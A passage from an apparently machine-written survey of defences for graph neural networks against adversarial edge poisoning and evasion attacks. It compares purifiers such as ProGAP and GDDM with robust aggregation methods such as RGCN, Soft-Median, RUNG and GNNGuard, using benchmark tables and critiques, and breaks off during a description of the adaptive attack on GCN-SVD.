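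A further test on Citeseer shows that separating the two networks has not removed the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A version of GPR-GAE that cleaned the graph in one pass and then deleted low-scoring edges had higher clean accuracy than the full version, but lost more accuracy under attack.

### Carrying a purifier to a new graph

GPR-GAE's first weight matrix has one row per node feature, so a purifier trained on Cora can't be used on a graph with different features. The defender has to train a new purifier for each graph. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this retraining with ProGAP, which trains an edge detector once and then adapts it with a few extra parameters.

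The detector first trains on a source graph attacked with PGD, where it learns to separate the added edges from the original ones. Its score for an edge combines the output of a small network with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. On the target graph, the detector is frozen, and two learned vectors, called prompts, are added to the features of certain nodes before it scores the edges. One prompt is for nodes linked mostly to low-degree nodes, and the other for nodes linked mostly to nodes that don't resemble their neighbours. The prompts and the final classifier train together on the target graph's labels and some pseudo-labels.

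The source graphs were PubMed and two networks of Amazon products, Computers and Photo. The table gives accuracy after Metattack poisoned 25% of the target graph's edges. GADC, a robust architecture, was the strongest competing method on the first three graphs.

| Target graph | GADC | GPR-GAE | ProGAP from PubMed | ProGAP from Computers | ProGAP from Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.7 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
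| Citeseer | 68.9 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| Cora-ML | 77.0 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| PubMed | 75.4 | 84.0 | 83.6 (no transfer) | 83.4 | 83.6 |

A detector trained on product networks can evidently help on citation networks, but the choice of source network matters, and a defender may not know which one to pick. With Photo as the source, ProGAP does worse than GADC on Citeseer, and its clean accuracy on Cora is 77.5%, compared with 80.5% when the source is PubMed.

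Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP was best in 22 of 28 settings. All 22 were among the 24 settings with an attack; on each of the four clean graphs, another method was more accurate. For each setting, the count uses ProGAP's best result across its three source graphs.

ProGAP's lead over GPR-GAE on the three smaller graphs is weak evidence. In this test, GPR-GAE reached only 66.1% on clean Cora, where Lee and Park's GCN kept its full 79.4%, and its accuracy hardly changed under any attack. Its settings were probably wrong, or it was suppressing most of the edges. On PubMed, where it worked normally, GPR-GAE beat all three versions of ProGAP under two of the six attacks. Xue and colleagues left GPR-GAE out of their adaptive tests, in which ProGAP reached 71.5% and Soft-Median reached 63.2% on Cora under an evasion attack.

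ProGAP is faster than GPR-GAE, taking 10 seconds on PubMed compared with 53. But it still relies heavily on linked nodes having similar features. Without the cosine similarity, its accuracy on Cora under Metattack fell from 77.4% to 65.7%, whereas removing either prompt lowered it by two to three points. Xue and colleagues nevertheless report that ProGAP beat the other defences on the heterophilous graphs Chameleon and Squirrel.

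*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a purifier trained on Cora to PubMed without retraining. The model, GDDM, learns to rebuild a graph step by step from the degrees of its nodes, so it doesn't matter that the two graphs have different features. At each step it keeps only edges that also exist in the attacked graph, and at the end it removes some edges between dissimilar nodes. The transfer relies on the two graphs having similar degree distributions, and both are citation networks.

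When Nettack made five changes per target on PubMed, GDDM trained on Cora classified 86.9% of the targets correctly, compared with 65.8% for a GCN and 83.5% for GCN-Jaccard. For this result, He and colleagues gave the model a list of the attacked nodes, and it first removed all their edges. Without the list, its accuracy was 77.4%, well below the simple Jaccard filter's.

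## RGCN, Soft-Median and RUNG: changing how neighbours are averaged

RGCN, Soft-Median and RUNG all change AGG, the rule by which a layer combines neighbours. They delete no nodes, so coverage is 100%.

### RGCN: less weight for uncertain neighbours

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed RGCN in 2019. It represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a vector of means μ and a vector of variances σ. The means do the work of an ordinary representation. The variances should rise when someone tampers with a node, because attackers tend to create unusual links, and a node with high variance then gets less weight. For node i, a layer computes

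α_j = exp(−γ σ_j)

μ_i′ = ρ( Σ_j [ μ_j ⊙ α_j / √(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ) ] W_μ )

σ_i′ = ρ( Σ_j [ σ_j ⊙ α_j ⊙ α_j / (d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ) ] W_σ )

The sums run over i and its neighbours, ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, ρ is a function such as ReLU, and γ sets how strongly variance reduces a node's weight. With γ = 0, the equation for the means is an ordinary GCN layer. The weights enter the second equation twice because the variance of a weighted sum of independent representations depends on the squares of the weights. Zhu and colleagues assume this independence for convenience. After the last layer, the network draws a sample from each node's Gaussian and applies softmax to it.

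Suppose that in the toy example γ = 1, *t* and its true neighbours have a variance of 0.1, and the foreign node has a variance of 1. Their weights are then 0.90 and 0.37 respectively, and the average becomes (0.90 × 1.8 − 0.37 × 2)/4 ≈ +0.22, so *t* stays in class A. If the foreign node also has a variance of 0.1, every score shrinks by the same factor and the average is negative again.

RGCN's design does not ensure that a false neighbour has a high variance. The model computes the first variances from each node's own features, before any message passing, and a genuine paper from another class has ordinary features. The rule also never compares a neighbour with the node it is linked to. Zhu and colleagues report that the first-layer variances of targets rise as Nettack makes more changes. But by their equations, those variances depend only on the node's features and the learned weights.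 The attack changed only edges, so the rise would have to come from retraining the weights.

On clean graphs, RGCN matched or slightly beat a GCN, with 82.8% against 81.5% on Cora, 71.2% against 70.9% on Citeseer and 79.1% against 79.0% on PubMed. The paper also tested RGCN against randomly added edges (up to as many as the graph already had), Nettack, and the evasion attack RL-S2V. It plots the accuracies under attack without listing them, and RGCN's curve lies above those of a GCN and a GAT throughout. None of these attacks was adapted to RGCN, and the targeted ones hit only nodes with more than ten neighbours, which are the hardest to attack.

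### Soft-Median and the breakdown point

Geisler and colleagues introduced Soft-Median in 2021, in the same paper as PR-BCD. An exact median is awkward to train through, so they use a weighted average in which the weights fall with distance from the median. For a node whose neighbourhood (including itself) has representations x₁, …, x_n with d entries each, the output is

Σ_v s_v x_v, where s_v = exp( −c_v / (T√d) ) / Σ_u exp( −c_u / (T√d) )

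Here c_v is the distance from x_v to x̄, the vector of entry-by-entry medians. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights fall as c_v grows. A very high T gives the plain average, and as T approaches zero the output becomes the representation closest to x̄. In a GCN, the layer also multiplies each s_v by the edge's usual weight and rescales the result.

With one foreign neighbour, the median score in the toy example is +0.4. At T = 0.5, the foreign score of −2 gets 0.5% of the weight, *t* and the +0.6 neighbour get 41% each, and the +1.0 neighbour gets 18%, so the output is +0.50.

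The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of its inputs that an attacker must control to move its output arbitrarily far. For an average of n scores it is 1/n, because one extreme score is enough. Geisler and colleagues prove that Soft-Median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, or about one half, which is the best possible value. This high breakdown point is why the median in the toy example fails only at the third foreign neighbour.

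A high breakdown point keeps the output bounded but does not guarantee the right class. Suppose *t*'s own score were −0.3 instead of +0.2. Without an attack, Soft-Median would still give +0.62. Two foreign neighbours at −2 would lower this to −0.20 and flip the prediction, although the attacker controls only two of the five scores. The guarantee also covers only one layer, and in the next layer some of the "true" neighbours may already have corrupted representations.

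Geisler and colleagues mostly tested a version called Soft-Median GDC, which first replaces the graph's edges with weighted links from each node to up to 64 nodes that a PageRank calculation ranks as closest. They write that the defence would lose much of its robustness without this step. The step gives a paper with two citations many more inputs for the median, but it means that the defence changes the graph as well as the averaging. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML, in percent, under PR-BCD evasion attacks adapted to each model.

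| Model | Clean | 10% of edges | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 14.1 |
| GCN with the PageRank links | 84.2 | 64.5 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Soft-Median with the PageRank links | 82.4 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |

At a budget of 10%, the median accounts for most of the gain over a GCN. At 100%, about two thirds of the gain comes from the links alone. Soft-Median kept 75.2% when the attacker computed the 10% attack against a GCN and transferred it, six points more than under the adaptive attack.

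### RUNG: a penalty that stops growing

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains why median-like rules weaken as false neighbours accumulate. An average minimises the sum of squared distances to the scores, so a distant score pulls harder than a near one. A median minimises the sum of plain distances, so every score pulls equally hard at any distance. One false neighbour therefore does limited harm, but its pull never vanishes, and the harm grows as more are added. Two other robust architectures, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, use the same principle, and Hou and colleagues found that they weakened in much the same way as Soft-Median.

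Their own network, RUNG, replaces the plain distance y with the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians already used to reduce this kind of bias:

ρ_γ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and γ/2 otherwise

The ρ and γ here are unrelated to RGCN's. The penalty's slope is 1 − y/γ up to the threshold γ and zero beyond it, so a neighbour further away than γ has no influence.

The next table applies four rules to *t*, with T = 0.5 for Soft-Median and γ = 2 for the penalty.

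| Foreign neighbours | Average | Median | Soft-Median | Lowest total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| 2 | −0.44 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.60 |
| 3 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.15 | −2.00 |

With up to two foreign neighbours, the penalty's result does not change, while the median drifts. With three, the total penalty is lowest at the attacker's score, and both median rules also do worse than the average because they start to treat the true neighbours as the outliers.

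RUNG's full objective adds a term that ties each node to its own features:

Σ ρ_γ( ‖fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ‖ ) over all edges + λ Σ ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖² over all nodes

An ordinary network computes fᵢ⁽⁰⁾ from node i's features alone, dᵢ is the node's degree, and λ sets the strength of the tie. Each layer then takes one step towards the minimum by averaging a node's neighbours and its own fᵢ⁽⁰⁾, with edge weights

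Wᵢⱼ = max( 0, 1/(2yᵢⱼ) − 1/(2γ) )

where yᵢⱼ is the distance inside ρ_γ. The weight reaches zero at the threshold, so the layer in effect deletes the edge, as GNNGuard does by a different rule. Hou and colleagues prove that no step raises the objective. The steps can still settle in a local minimum, which may even help. With three foreign neighbours in the toy example, +0.60 remains a local minimum, and a search that starts near *t*'s own score of +0.2 can end there.

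They compared the architectures on Cora-ML under adaptive PGD evasion attacks. The first three numeric columns give accuracy over the whole test set. The others give accuracy on chosen target nodes, with attack budgets relative to each target's degree.

| Model | Clean | 10% of edges | 40% of edges | Targets, clean | 100% of degree | 150% of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without edges | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
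| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 48.4 | 82.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 69.1 | 46.1 | 84.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft-Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 58.1 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 8.0 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 65.1 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

RGCN's advantage from 2019 has almost disappeared. Soft-Median collapses as the budget rises from 100% to 150% of a target's degree, as the breakdown point would suggest, because false neighbours begin to outnumber true ones in that range. RUNG does far better on the targets, although several of those figures have standard deviations of around ten points. Over the whole test set, it leads Soft-Median by only 0.2 points at a budget of 10% and by 7 points at 40%.

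At the largest attack budgets, RUNG is about as accurate as a network that ignores the edges, but it still benefits from the edges on a clean graph. On Citeseer, it is slightly less accurate than such a network once the attacker changes 30% of edges (66.5% against 67.7%). A smaller γ kept accuracy on Cora above 70% even when the attacker changed more than half of the edges, but it lowers clean accuracy, and a defender would need to know the budget in advance to choose it.

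An attacker can respond by choosing false neighbours that lie within the threshold. The adaptive attacks on RUNG did this, favouring edges with small feature differences. Each of these edges does less damage, so RUNG works partly by pushing attackers towards them.

### Small neighbourhoods, altered features and false labels

A better average does little to help a node with one true neighbour and three false ones. RGCN has no defence here unless the false neighbours have high variances. Soft-Median depends on the PageRank links to supply more genuine inputs, and RUNG depends on the node's own features. Low-degree nodes can still be better protected than under other defences. For Soft-Median's forerunner, the Soft Medoid, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) reports relative gains in robustness of up to 450% overall and 700% in low-degree cases.

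The three designs respond differently to altered features. If an attacker drastically changes a neighbour's features, Soft-Median and RUNG treat that neighbour like any other outlier. If the attacker changes the target's own features, RUNG is the most vulnerable. Suppose *t*'s score becomes −2 while its neighbours stay at +1.0 and +0.6. Both neighbours are then more than γ = 2 away from *t*, so RUNG gives them no weight and *t* stays at −2. Soft-Median would instead give *t*'s own score less weight and return +0.71.

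The main experiments on all three networks changed only edges, so they provide little evidence on this point. The closest test is by Hou and colleagues, who let an attacker add 100 new nodes to Citeseer. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 28.1% for a GCN, 38.9% for Soft-Median and 51.1% for RUNG.

None of these rules can correct poisoned training labels. They limit the effect of a neighbour's representation, but the network still learns its weights from the labels it receives. RUNG and Soft-Median can help against poisoned edges. When Hou and colleagues changed 40% of Cora-ML's edges before training, RUNG reached 64.6% accuracy, Soft-Median 58.6% and a GCN 48.7%.

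### What it costs to replace the model

Adopting a robust architecture means building a different network, training it on labelled nodes, tuning it and checking its clean accuracy again.

RGCN adds the most to each layer, using separate weight matrices for means and variances. It also needs an extra training term to keep the first-layer distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Its running time still grows only linearly with the numbers of nodes and edges. Soft-Median adds no learned weights. Geisler and colleagues suggest tuning an ordinary model first, then lowering T until robustness stops improving or the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable.

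RUNG needs a network that transforms the features first and spreads the results afterwards, as APPNP does. When Hou and colleagues put its rule into a GCN, where each layer does both, accuracy on Cora-ML with 40% of edges changed was 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original RUNG. Transforming the features in every layer changes the distances between nodes, so an edge that looks suspicious in one layer may look harmless in the next. An organisation that already uses a GCN therefore can't get RUNG's full benefit just by replacing its averaging function.

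Memory is the main obstacle to using Soft-Median on large graphs. With up to 64 links per node, OGB-arXiv has as many as 10.8 million links, about nine times the number of edges in the original graph. On Products, a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, a three-layer GCN already needs about 30 GB of memory, and Geisler and colleagues had to shrink Soft-Median GDC to fit it on the same hardware. They also built Soft-Median into PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs that passes messages only once, over PageRank neighbours. The table gives accuracy before and after a PR-BCD attack on 10% of edges, transferred from a GCN.

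| Model | OGB-arXiv | Products |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6 / 23.5 | 75.1 / 46.5 |
| Soft-Median GDC | 66.6 / 42.0 | 65.6 / 58.0 |
| PPRGo | 69.9 / 50.7 | 75.7 / 67.2 |
| Soft-Median PPRGo | 68.4 / 56.7 | 74.9 / 69.5 |

Shrinking the network contributed to a 9.5-point loss of clean accuracy on Products. With PPRGo, the loss is under one point, but PPRGo alone provides most of the robustness. Soft-Median adds more against targeted attacks. On the citation graph of 111 million papers, an adaptive attacker with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree changed 92.5% of predictions with PPRGo alone and 32.5% with Soft-Median added. Both versions needed about 2.8 GB of memory and 15 seconds per attack step.

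The computation RUNG needs also grows linearly with the size of the graph, but its standard version has ten rounds of message passing and recomputes the edge weights in each. Three to five rounds give reasonably good results. On OGB-arXiv, RUNG's clean accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for Soft-Median and 71.9% for a GCN. After a PR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges, accuracy was 61.2% for RUNG, 50.1% for Soft-Median and 41.8% for the GCN.

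## GNNGuard: filtering edges inside the network

Like RUNG, GNNGuard can give an edge zero weight, but it bases the weight on how similar the two nodes are instead of the distance between them. *GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) presents it as an addition to existing GNNs. The GNN computes messages between nodes as usual, and GNNGuard multiplies each message by the weight of its edge. It is intended for poisoning attacks, so the network trains on the corrupted graph with the filter already in place.

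### What happens in each layer

For two linked nodes u and v, each layer starts from the cosine similarity of their current representations:

s_uv = h_u · h_v / (‖h_u‖ ‖h_v‖)

In the first layer, h_u and h_v are the nodes' raw features. In later layers, they are the output of the layer before.

GNNGuard then turns the similarities into weights. If n_u is the number of u's neighbours whose similarity to u is not zero, the weights for a neighbour v and for u itself are

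α_uv = ( s_uv / Σ s_uw ) · n_u / (n_u + 1), with the sum over all neighbours w of u

α_uu = 1 / (n_u + 1)

The node keeps the weight it would have in a plain average, and its neighbours divide the rest in proportion to their similarity.

In the toy example, each node has only a single score, so suppose that the similarities come from longer feature vectors behind the scores.

| Node | Score | Similarity to *t* | Weight in a plain average | Weight in GNNGuard |
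|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* itself | +0.2 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True neighbour | +1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| True neighbour | +0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Foreign node | −2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The weighted average is +0.58, compared with −0.05 for the plain average, so *t* stays in class A even before GNNGuard deletes anything.

The next step is pruning. GNNGuard puts the edge's two weights into a vector c_uv = [α_uv, α_vu] and keeps the edge only if

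σ( c_uv W ) ≥ P₀

where W is a learned set of parameters, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and P₀ is a threshold of 0.5. It uses both weights because an edge can matter more at one end than at the other. If the foreign node has no neighbour except *t*, its weight for *t* is 0.5, despite the similarity of 0.05. Pruning the foreign edge raises *t*'s result to +0.65.

Deleting many edges between one layer and the next can make training unstable, so GNNGuard also has a memory. With α̂ for the weights after pruning, the final weight in layer k is

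ω_uv⁽ᵏ⁾ = β ω_uv⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − β) α̂_uv⁽ᵏ⁾

The network learns the coefficient β, which lies between 0 and 1, except in the first layer, where it is zero. The memory also makes pruning less complete. If β = 0.5 and the first layer keeps the foreign edge at 0.036, the edge still has a weight of 0.018 in the second layer, even if that layer prunes it.

Unlike a median, this rule doesn't need true neighbours to outnumber false ones. With three false neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.05, the result before pruning is still +0.42. But a single false neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 brings it down to −0.12, which is worse than the plain average. A NeurIPS reviewer of *GNNGuard* (2020) raised this problem, noting that an attacker could favour edges between similar nodes or alter features to avoid detection. Mujkanovic and colleagues later included GNNGuard among the seven defences they attacked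 adaptively.

### The published method and the released code

When Mujkanovic and colleagues reimplemented GNNGuard, they found that the code Zhang and Zitnik released differs from their formulas. The code switches off the learned pruning and instead deletes every edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. It also doesn't backpropagate through the edge weight calculation during training, except for the memory.

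Another change makes the filter less gradual. The code applies the exponential function to each surviving weight, which turns values between 0 and 1 into values between 1 and about 2.7, so before the GCN's usual rescaling no surviving neighbour can count for more than about 2.7 times as much as another. If the foreign node's similarity is 0.12, just above the cut-off, the published formula gives *t* a result of +0.45 before pruning. The code gives about +0.11 if the weights at every node have the same total.

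GRB, the code library of the Graph Robustness Benchmark, uses the same cut-off of 0.1 and leaves learned pruning off by default. Its version has no memory coefficient, and an edge that one layer deletes stays deleted in later layers. Results labelled "GNNGuard" can therefore come from noticeably different defences.

The code is also slower than the published method. Zhang and Zitnik calculate that the method's running time grows linearly with the number of edges. However, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) points out that the released code computes similarities between all pairs of nodes. OGB-arXiv has about 29 billion such pairs but only 1.2 million edges. GRB's version also compares all pairs, which probably explains why GNNGuard could not handle the large graphs in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. The 2022 paper introduces a more efficient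 variant, EGNNGuard, which compares only linked nodes.

### Purifier or architecture?

GNNGuard deletes edges, as GCN-Jaccard does, but inside the network, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. Mujkanovic and colleagues call it an architecture in their survey of 49 defences, because they count a defence as improving the graph only if it makes its changes before any message passing. *TopFeaRe*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Fan, Chen and colleagues, instead lists GNNGuard with GCN-SVD and GCN-Jaccard as purification, which it defines by the purpose of eliminating the attacker's changes.

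A method can count as purification even if its filter trains together with the classifier. Jin and colleagues include methods that learn a cleaned graph during training, and Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise class Pro-GNN as a way of improving the graph. Unlike Pro-GNN, GNNGuard never produces a single cleaned graph, because each layer computes its own edge weights from the current representations. A defender can add GNNGuard to many GNNs but has to train each of them with it, whereas several classifiers can share one purified graph.

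In practice, GNNGuard works partly like a purifier. The first layer of the released code applies a fixed cut-off to the similarity of raw features, so a defender could make the same deletions once, before training. Zhang and Zitnik used two-layer networks, so only the second layer's deletions depend on what the network has learned. The cut-off is stricter than GCN-Jaccard's threshold of zero. If two papers each contain 18 words from the vocabulary and share one, their cosine similarity is 1/18, or about 0.06. GNNGuard deletes the edge between them, while GCN-Jaccard keeps it.

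To compare the two families, it is more useful to classify defences by when they act, because this determines what a defender has to retrain. GNNGuard then counts as a robust architecture. But its accuracy is mainly evidence for similarity filtering, and little evidence on whether robust averaging works. A first place for GNNGuard in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that architectures in general beat purifiers. A better test would compare it with a one-off filter that uses the same cosine cut-off, to show what recomputing the decision in every layer adds. Zhang and Zitnik did not include such a filter. GNNGuard also shares the weakness of similarity filters on heterophilous graphs. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, for example, it pruned every edge of Chameleon.

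### The original experiments

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five GNNs: a GCN, a GAT, GIN, JK-Net and GraphSAINT. GIN adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, JK-Net combines the outputs of several layers, and GraphSAINT trains on samples of the graph.

Zhang and Zitnik used four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, a citation network they call ogbn-arxiv, and a network of 22,552 interacting human proteins, where the task is to predict which diseases a protein may cause. *Appendices to "GNNGUARD"* gives the size of their ogbn-arxiv as 31,971 papers, less than a fifth of the full OGB-arXiv.

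All the attacks poisoned the graph before training:

- In the direct attack, Nettack changed as many of the target's own edges as the target had neighbours.
- In the influence attack, Nettack changed the edges of five of the target's neighbours, with a budget for each neighbour equal to its degree.
- In the non-targeted attack, Metattack changed 20% of all edges.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five GNNs. The figures for the direct and influence attacks cover 40 target nodes, and those for Metattack cover the whole test set.

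| Attack | Graph | No defence | Jaccard filtering | SVD filtering | RGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Cora | 25.9 | 43.5 | 42.0 | 21.9 | 67.2 |
| Direct | Citeseer | 23.9 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 25.4 | 75.7 |
| Direct | ogbn-arxiv | 26.8 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 24.5 | 51.9 |
| Direct | Proteins | 21.8 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| Influence | Cora | 45.8 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 60.6 | 69.5 |
| Influence | Citeseer | 47.4 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 80.1 |
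| Influence | ogbn-arxiv | 56.4 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| Influence | Proteins | 47.6 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 67.1 |
| Metattack | Cora | 60.1 | 68.4 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 71.4 |
| Metattack | Citeseer | 60.9 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 69.0 |
| Metattack | ogbn-arxiv | 41.6 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Metattack | Proteins | 50.0 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 56.0 |

The paper's headline claim is that GNNGuard outperforms existing defences by 15.3% on average. This figure covers only the direct attacks and is the average gap, in percentage points, between GNNGuard and the best of the three earlier defences across the 20 combinations of GNN and graph. The same calculation gives about nine points for the influence attacks and 1.8 for Metattack. GNNGuard was the best defence in 17 of the 20 Metattack combinations, although the paper reports 19.

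Zhang and Zitnik also write that GNNGuard restores accuracy to roughly its level without an attack. On Citeseer, for example, a GCN with GNNGuard scored 72.0% under the direct attack, against 72.1% on the clean graph. But the clean figure covers all test nodes, while the attacked figure covers only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack. The 72.0% should therefore be compared with the targets' accuracy before the attack, which was close to 100%. GNNGuard still left 28% of the targets misclassified.

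Under direct attack on the protein network, GNNGuard scored between 43% and 49%, which is poor in absolute terms. Zhang and Zitnik turned the task into ten balanced yes-or-no problems, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

In one case where GNNGuard worked, the target was an ogbn-arxiv paper on internet technology with four citation links, all to papers on the same topic. Before the attack, GIN classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.536. After Nettack added four false links to papers on artificial intelligence, the retrained GIN classified it under that topic. With GNNGuard, GIN again classified it correctly, with a confidence of 0.489.

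GNNGuard's benefit depends heavily on how much of the graph the attacker changes. On Cora, it raised a GCN's accuracy under Metattack by 0.5 points when the attack changed 5% of edges, by 3.3 points at 10% and by 19.8 points at 25%.

GNNGuard barely changes accuracy on clean graphs. Across the 20 combinations, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.6, both on ogbn-arxiv, and averaged close to zero. A defender can therefore use GNNGuard on graphs like these without losing much accuracy, even if they doubt that anyone has attacked the graph.

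### Removing pruning or memory

Zhang and Zitnik tested the parts of GNNGuard separately on ogbn-arxiv, using the direct attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| GNN | No defence | Without pruning | Without memory | Full GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23.5 | 35.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| GAT | 21.0 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| GIN | 31.5 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| JK-Net | 33.5 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
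| GraphSAINT | 24.5 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 37.5 |

Reweighting edges without pruning any raises accuracy by about 15 points on average, and pruning adds another 10. It helps the GAT most, at 20.5 points, so the GAT's own learned weights evidently did not protect it from false neighbours.

The memory adds only 2.4 points, or about one target in 40. This is unsurprising, because a two-layer network can use the memory only once, to pass weights from the first layer to the second. Zhang and Zitnik report that the memory also made results vary less between runs.

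It is unclear which kind of pruning the table measures. The paper refers to the learned rule, but the released code disables it and uses the fixed cut-off. The learned rule would also be hard to train, because a yes-or-no decision gives W no useful gradient.

### Comparing structural roles instead of features

For heterophilous graphs, Zhang and Zitnik replaced the representations in the similarity formula with graphlet degree vectors. A graphlet is a small pattern of linked nodes, such as a triangle or a star, and the vector counts how often a node occupies each position in these patterns. Two nodes with very different features can then count as similar if the links around them form similar patterns.

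They tested this variant on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, each made of a ring with small house-shaped groups attached. The nodes had no features, and their six classes were structural roles, such as a particular corner of a house.

Under the direct attack, the five GNNs scored between 32.5% and 45.0% without a defence and between 71.5% and 77.5% with the structural version of GNNGuard. SVD filtering was the best earlier defence, at 59.5% to 65.0%. The paper reports a relative lead of 19.2% over the strongest baseline, which is 12.5 percentage points (77.5% against 65.0%).

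The test suits the method unusually well because the classes are defined by the same kind of structure that the filter compares. The variant also assumes that genuine neighbours resemble each other in some measurable way. A NeurIPS referee raised this objection and was not fully convinced by the structural experiment. In a real heterophilous graph, a defender would first have to find a similarity measure that separates true links from false ones.

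Structural similarity has another weakness against edge attacks. An attacker who adds false edges changes the patterns around a node, which the filter relies on, but not the node's raw features.

The protein network is a partial test on real data. Its node features are also graphlet counts, so ordinary GNNGuard already compares nodes by structural role there, at least in the first layer. Under direct attack, it beat the best earlier defence by an average of about nine points, the smallest margin of the four graphs.

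## The 2022 test with attacks designed for each defence

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard only with attacks that were not adapted to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an attack designed to beat it. By 2018, researchers had already used such attacks on image classifiers to get past ten methods for detecting attacks and break seven of nine other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore built a separate attack for each of seven graph defences.

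### Seven defences in four settings

Of the 49 defences, 11 change the graph, 18 the architecture and 20 the training. Mujkanovic and colleagues divided these groups into narrower types and usually took one highly cited defence from each. They chose the defences before running any experiments, so they did not pick ones they already knew would fail.

The defences tested include three that edit the graph (GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN) and three robust architectures (GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median GDC). Pro-GNN learns new edge weights while it trains the GCN. Its loss function favours a graph that stays close to the original, has few edges and low rank, and links nodes with similar features.

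The seventh defence, GRAND, changes the training. It makes several copies of the feature matrix, sets the features of random nodes to zero in each, and averages each node's features with those of nodes up to several steps away. It then trains an ordinary network to give similar predictions for all the copies.

The attacks were either global or local, and either evasion or poisoning, which gives four settings. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges. Local attacks could make up to twice as many changes as the target had neighbours. Each data split had 120 local targets, 20 from each of six degree groups, so that papers with many links counted as much as those with few.

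Mujkanovic and colleagues used two graphs. One was Citeseer, with 2,110 papers. They call the other Cora-ML, although it is the same size as the largest connected component of Cora.

The researchers ran several attacks in each setting and kept the strongest result at every budget. One of them, Meta-PGD, was new. It applies PGD to the gradients that Metattack computes through the training process. Another was a brute-force local attack that tries every change of a single edge around the target and makes the most harmful one.

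Many defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them for robustness without lowering clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way, which made it a stronger baseline.

### Why a filter based on past attacks fails

Many defences are designed by finding a property that distinguishes the edges a known attack adds, such as linking two nodes with no words in common, and then suppressing every edge with that property. An attacker who knows this can limit the search to edges that the defence does not suppress.

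Such a filter can still force the attacker to add more edges. Suppose the filter in the toy example deletes any link between *t* and a node with a score of −2, but keeps links to nodes with a score of −1.5. One such link lowers *t*'s average to +0.08, so *t* stays in class A. A second lowers it to −0.24 and flips the prediction, so the attacker needs two edges instead of one.

Real graphs give the attacker far more choice. The 2,485 papers in the Cora graph form about 3.1 million pairs, and a 5% budget lets the attacker change only 253 of them. A filter that ruled out 99% of the pairs would still leave about 31,000.

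GCN-Jaccard barely restricted the attacker. In the strongest global attacks, 2.4% of the altered pairs shared a class, compared with 2.3% for an undefended GCN, so the attacker could still link papers from different classes almost every time. GNNGuard restricted the attacker more, with 6.8% of the altered pairs sharing a class and their average Jaccard similarity rising from 0.028 to 0.095.

An adaptive attack can also fail even when the defence is not robust, for example because the defence deletes edges outright and that step has no useful gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced or switched off such steps while searching for harmful changes to the graph, then tested those changes on the intact defence.

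The researchers needed about half an hour of work to break GCN-Jaccard and about three days to break GCN-SVD. Breaking Pro-GNN took several tricks. At first, their changes to the graph worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the model they had attacked, so they attacked several copies trained with different seeds.

### How the attack broke GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest patterns of links, so Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that the filter removes. Gradients computed through the SVD are too unstable to help much, so the adaptive attack instead estimates how much of each possible edge would remain after filtering.

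Let v₁, …, v_r be the vectors that describe the r patterns the filter keeps. For node i, P_i is the sum of the squares of its entries in these vectors. The estimated surviving share of an edge between i and j is

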